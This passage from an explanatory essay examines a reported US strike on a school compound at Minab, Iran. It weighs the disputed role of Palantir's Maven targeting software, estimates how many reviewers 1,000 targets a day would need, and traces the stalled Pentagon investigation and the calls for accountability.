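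AI's role is disputed. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence, then ranks targets and recommends weapons. O'Connor cites press reports that blame over-reliance on AI, among other causes. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list, and say the compound had probably been on it long before the war. Just Security also reports that officials considered an error by an AI-assisted system unlikely.

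The second account fits the reported details better, since an old database entry is enough to explain the mistake. But Albergotti goes too far in suggesting that AI would probably not have made it. AI might have found the school by comparing recent images or searching the web, but it would have repeated the error if it had relied on the database. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

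### Was there time to review the targets?

American and Israeli forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough as AI shortens the time available, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

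The number of strikes can be used to estimate how much work reviewing them would require, although it doesn't show how long each review took. If each of 1,000 targets needs 20 minutes of one person's attention, the reviews take about 333 hours in total. Finishing within 24 hours would require 14 reviewers working continuously, or 42 working one eight-hour shift each.

| Review time per target | Total time for 1,000 targets | Reviewers working continuously for 24 hours | People working one eight-hour shift |
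|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 11 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 14 | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 | 250 |

The American military could easily find 42 people, and probably 250. So a thousand targets in a day does not prove that nobody had time to check them, especially since people can review fixed targets, such as the Minab compound, before a war starts. There is less time to check targets that the software finds during the fighting. If only five people checked 1,000 of those in a day, each target would get about seven minutes of one person's time, even if all five worked the full 24 hours.

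Twenty minutes would not have been enough by itself either. A reviewer who spent them reading the old database entry would have approved the school as a target, while two minutes looking at a recent satellite image might have saved it. An investigator should therefore ask what each reviewer looked at, as well as how long the review took. Review time is also an incomplete measure because software that preselects targets shapes how the operator thinks about the choice, as Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*.

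### Who has answered for Minab?

So far, no one has publicly checked whether human control existed in the Iran school strike. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth said the department was still investigating (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and President Trump suggested that "Iran or somebody else" was responsible. That month, a White House spokesperson said the department would publish a full report, according to Amnesty International. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July.

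Outsiders need the missing report because satellite images cannot show who bypassed the warnings, whether anyone ordered the optional vetting, what the reviewers saw or what Maven contributed. Without those answers, they can say that the military's information was wrong but not who deserves blame. An officer who knowingly ignored a warning about this building would deserve more blame than one who received hundreds of identical warnings that morning.

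Secrecy may explain part of the delay, since the findings could reveal how American intelligence works. But the Pentagon could publish the sequence of decisions without revealing its sources. One of the people who spoke to CNN said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.
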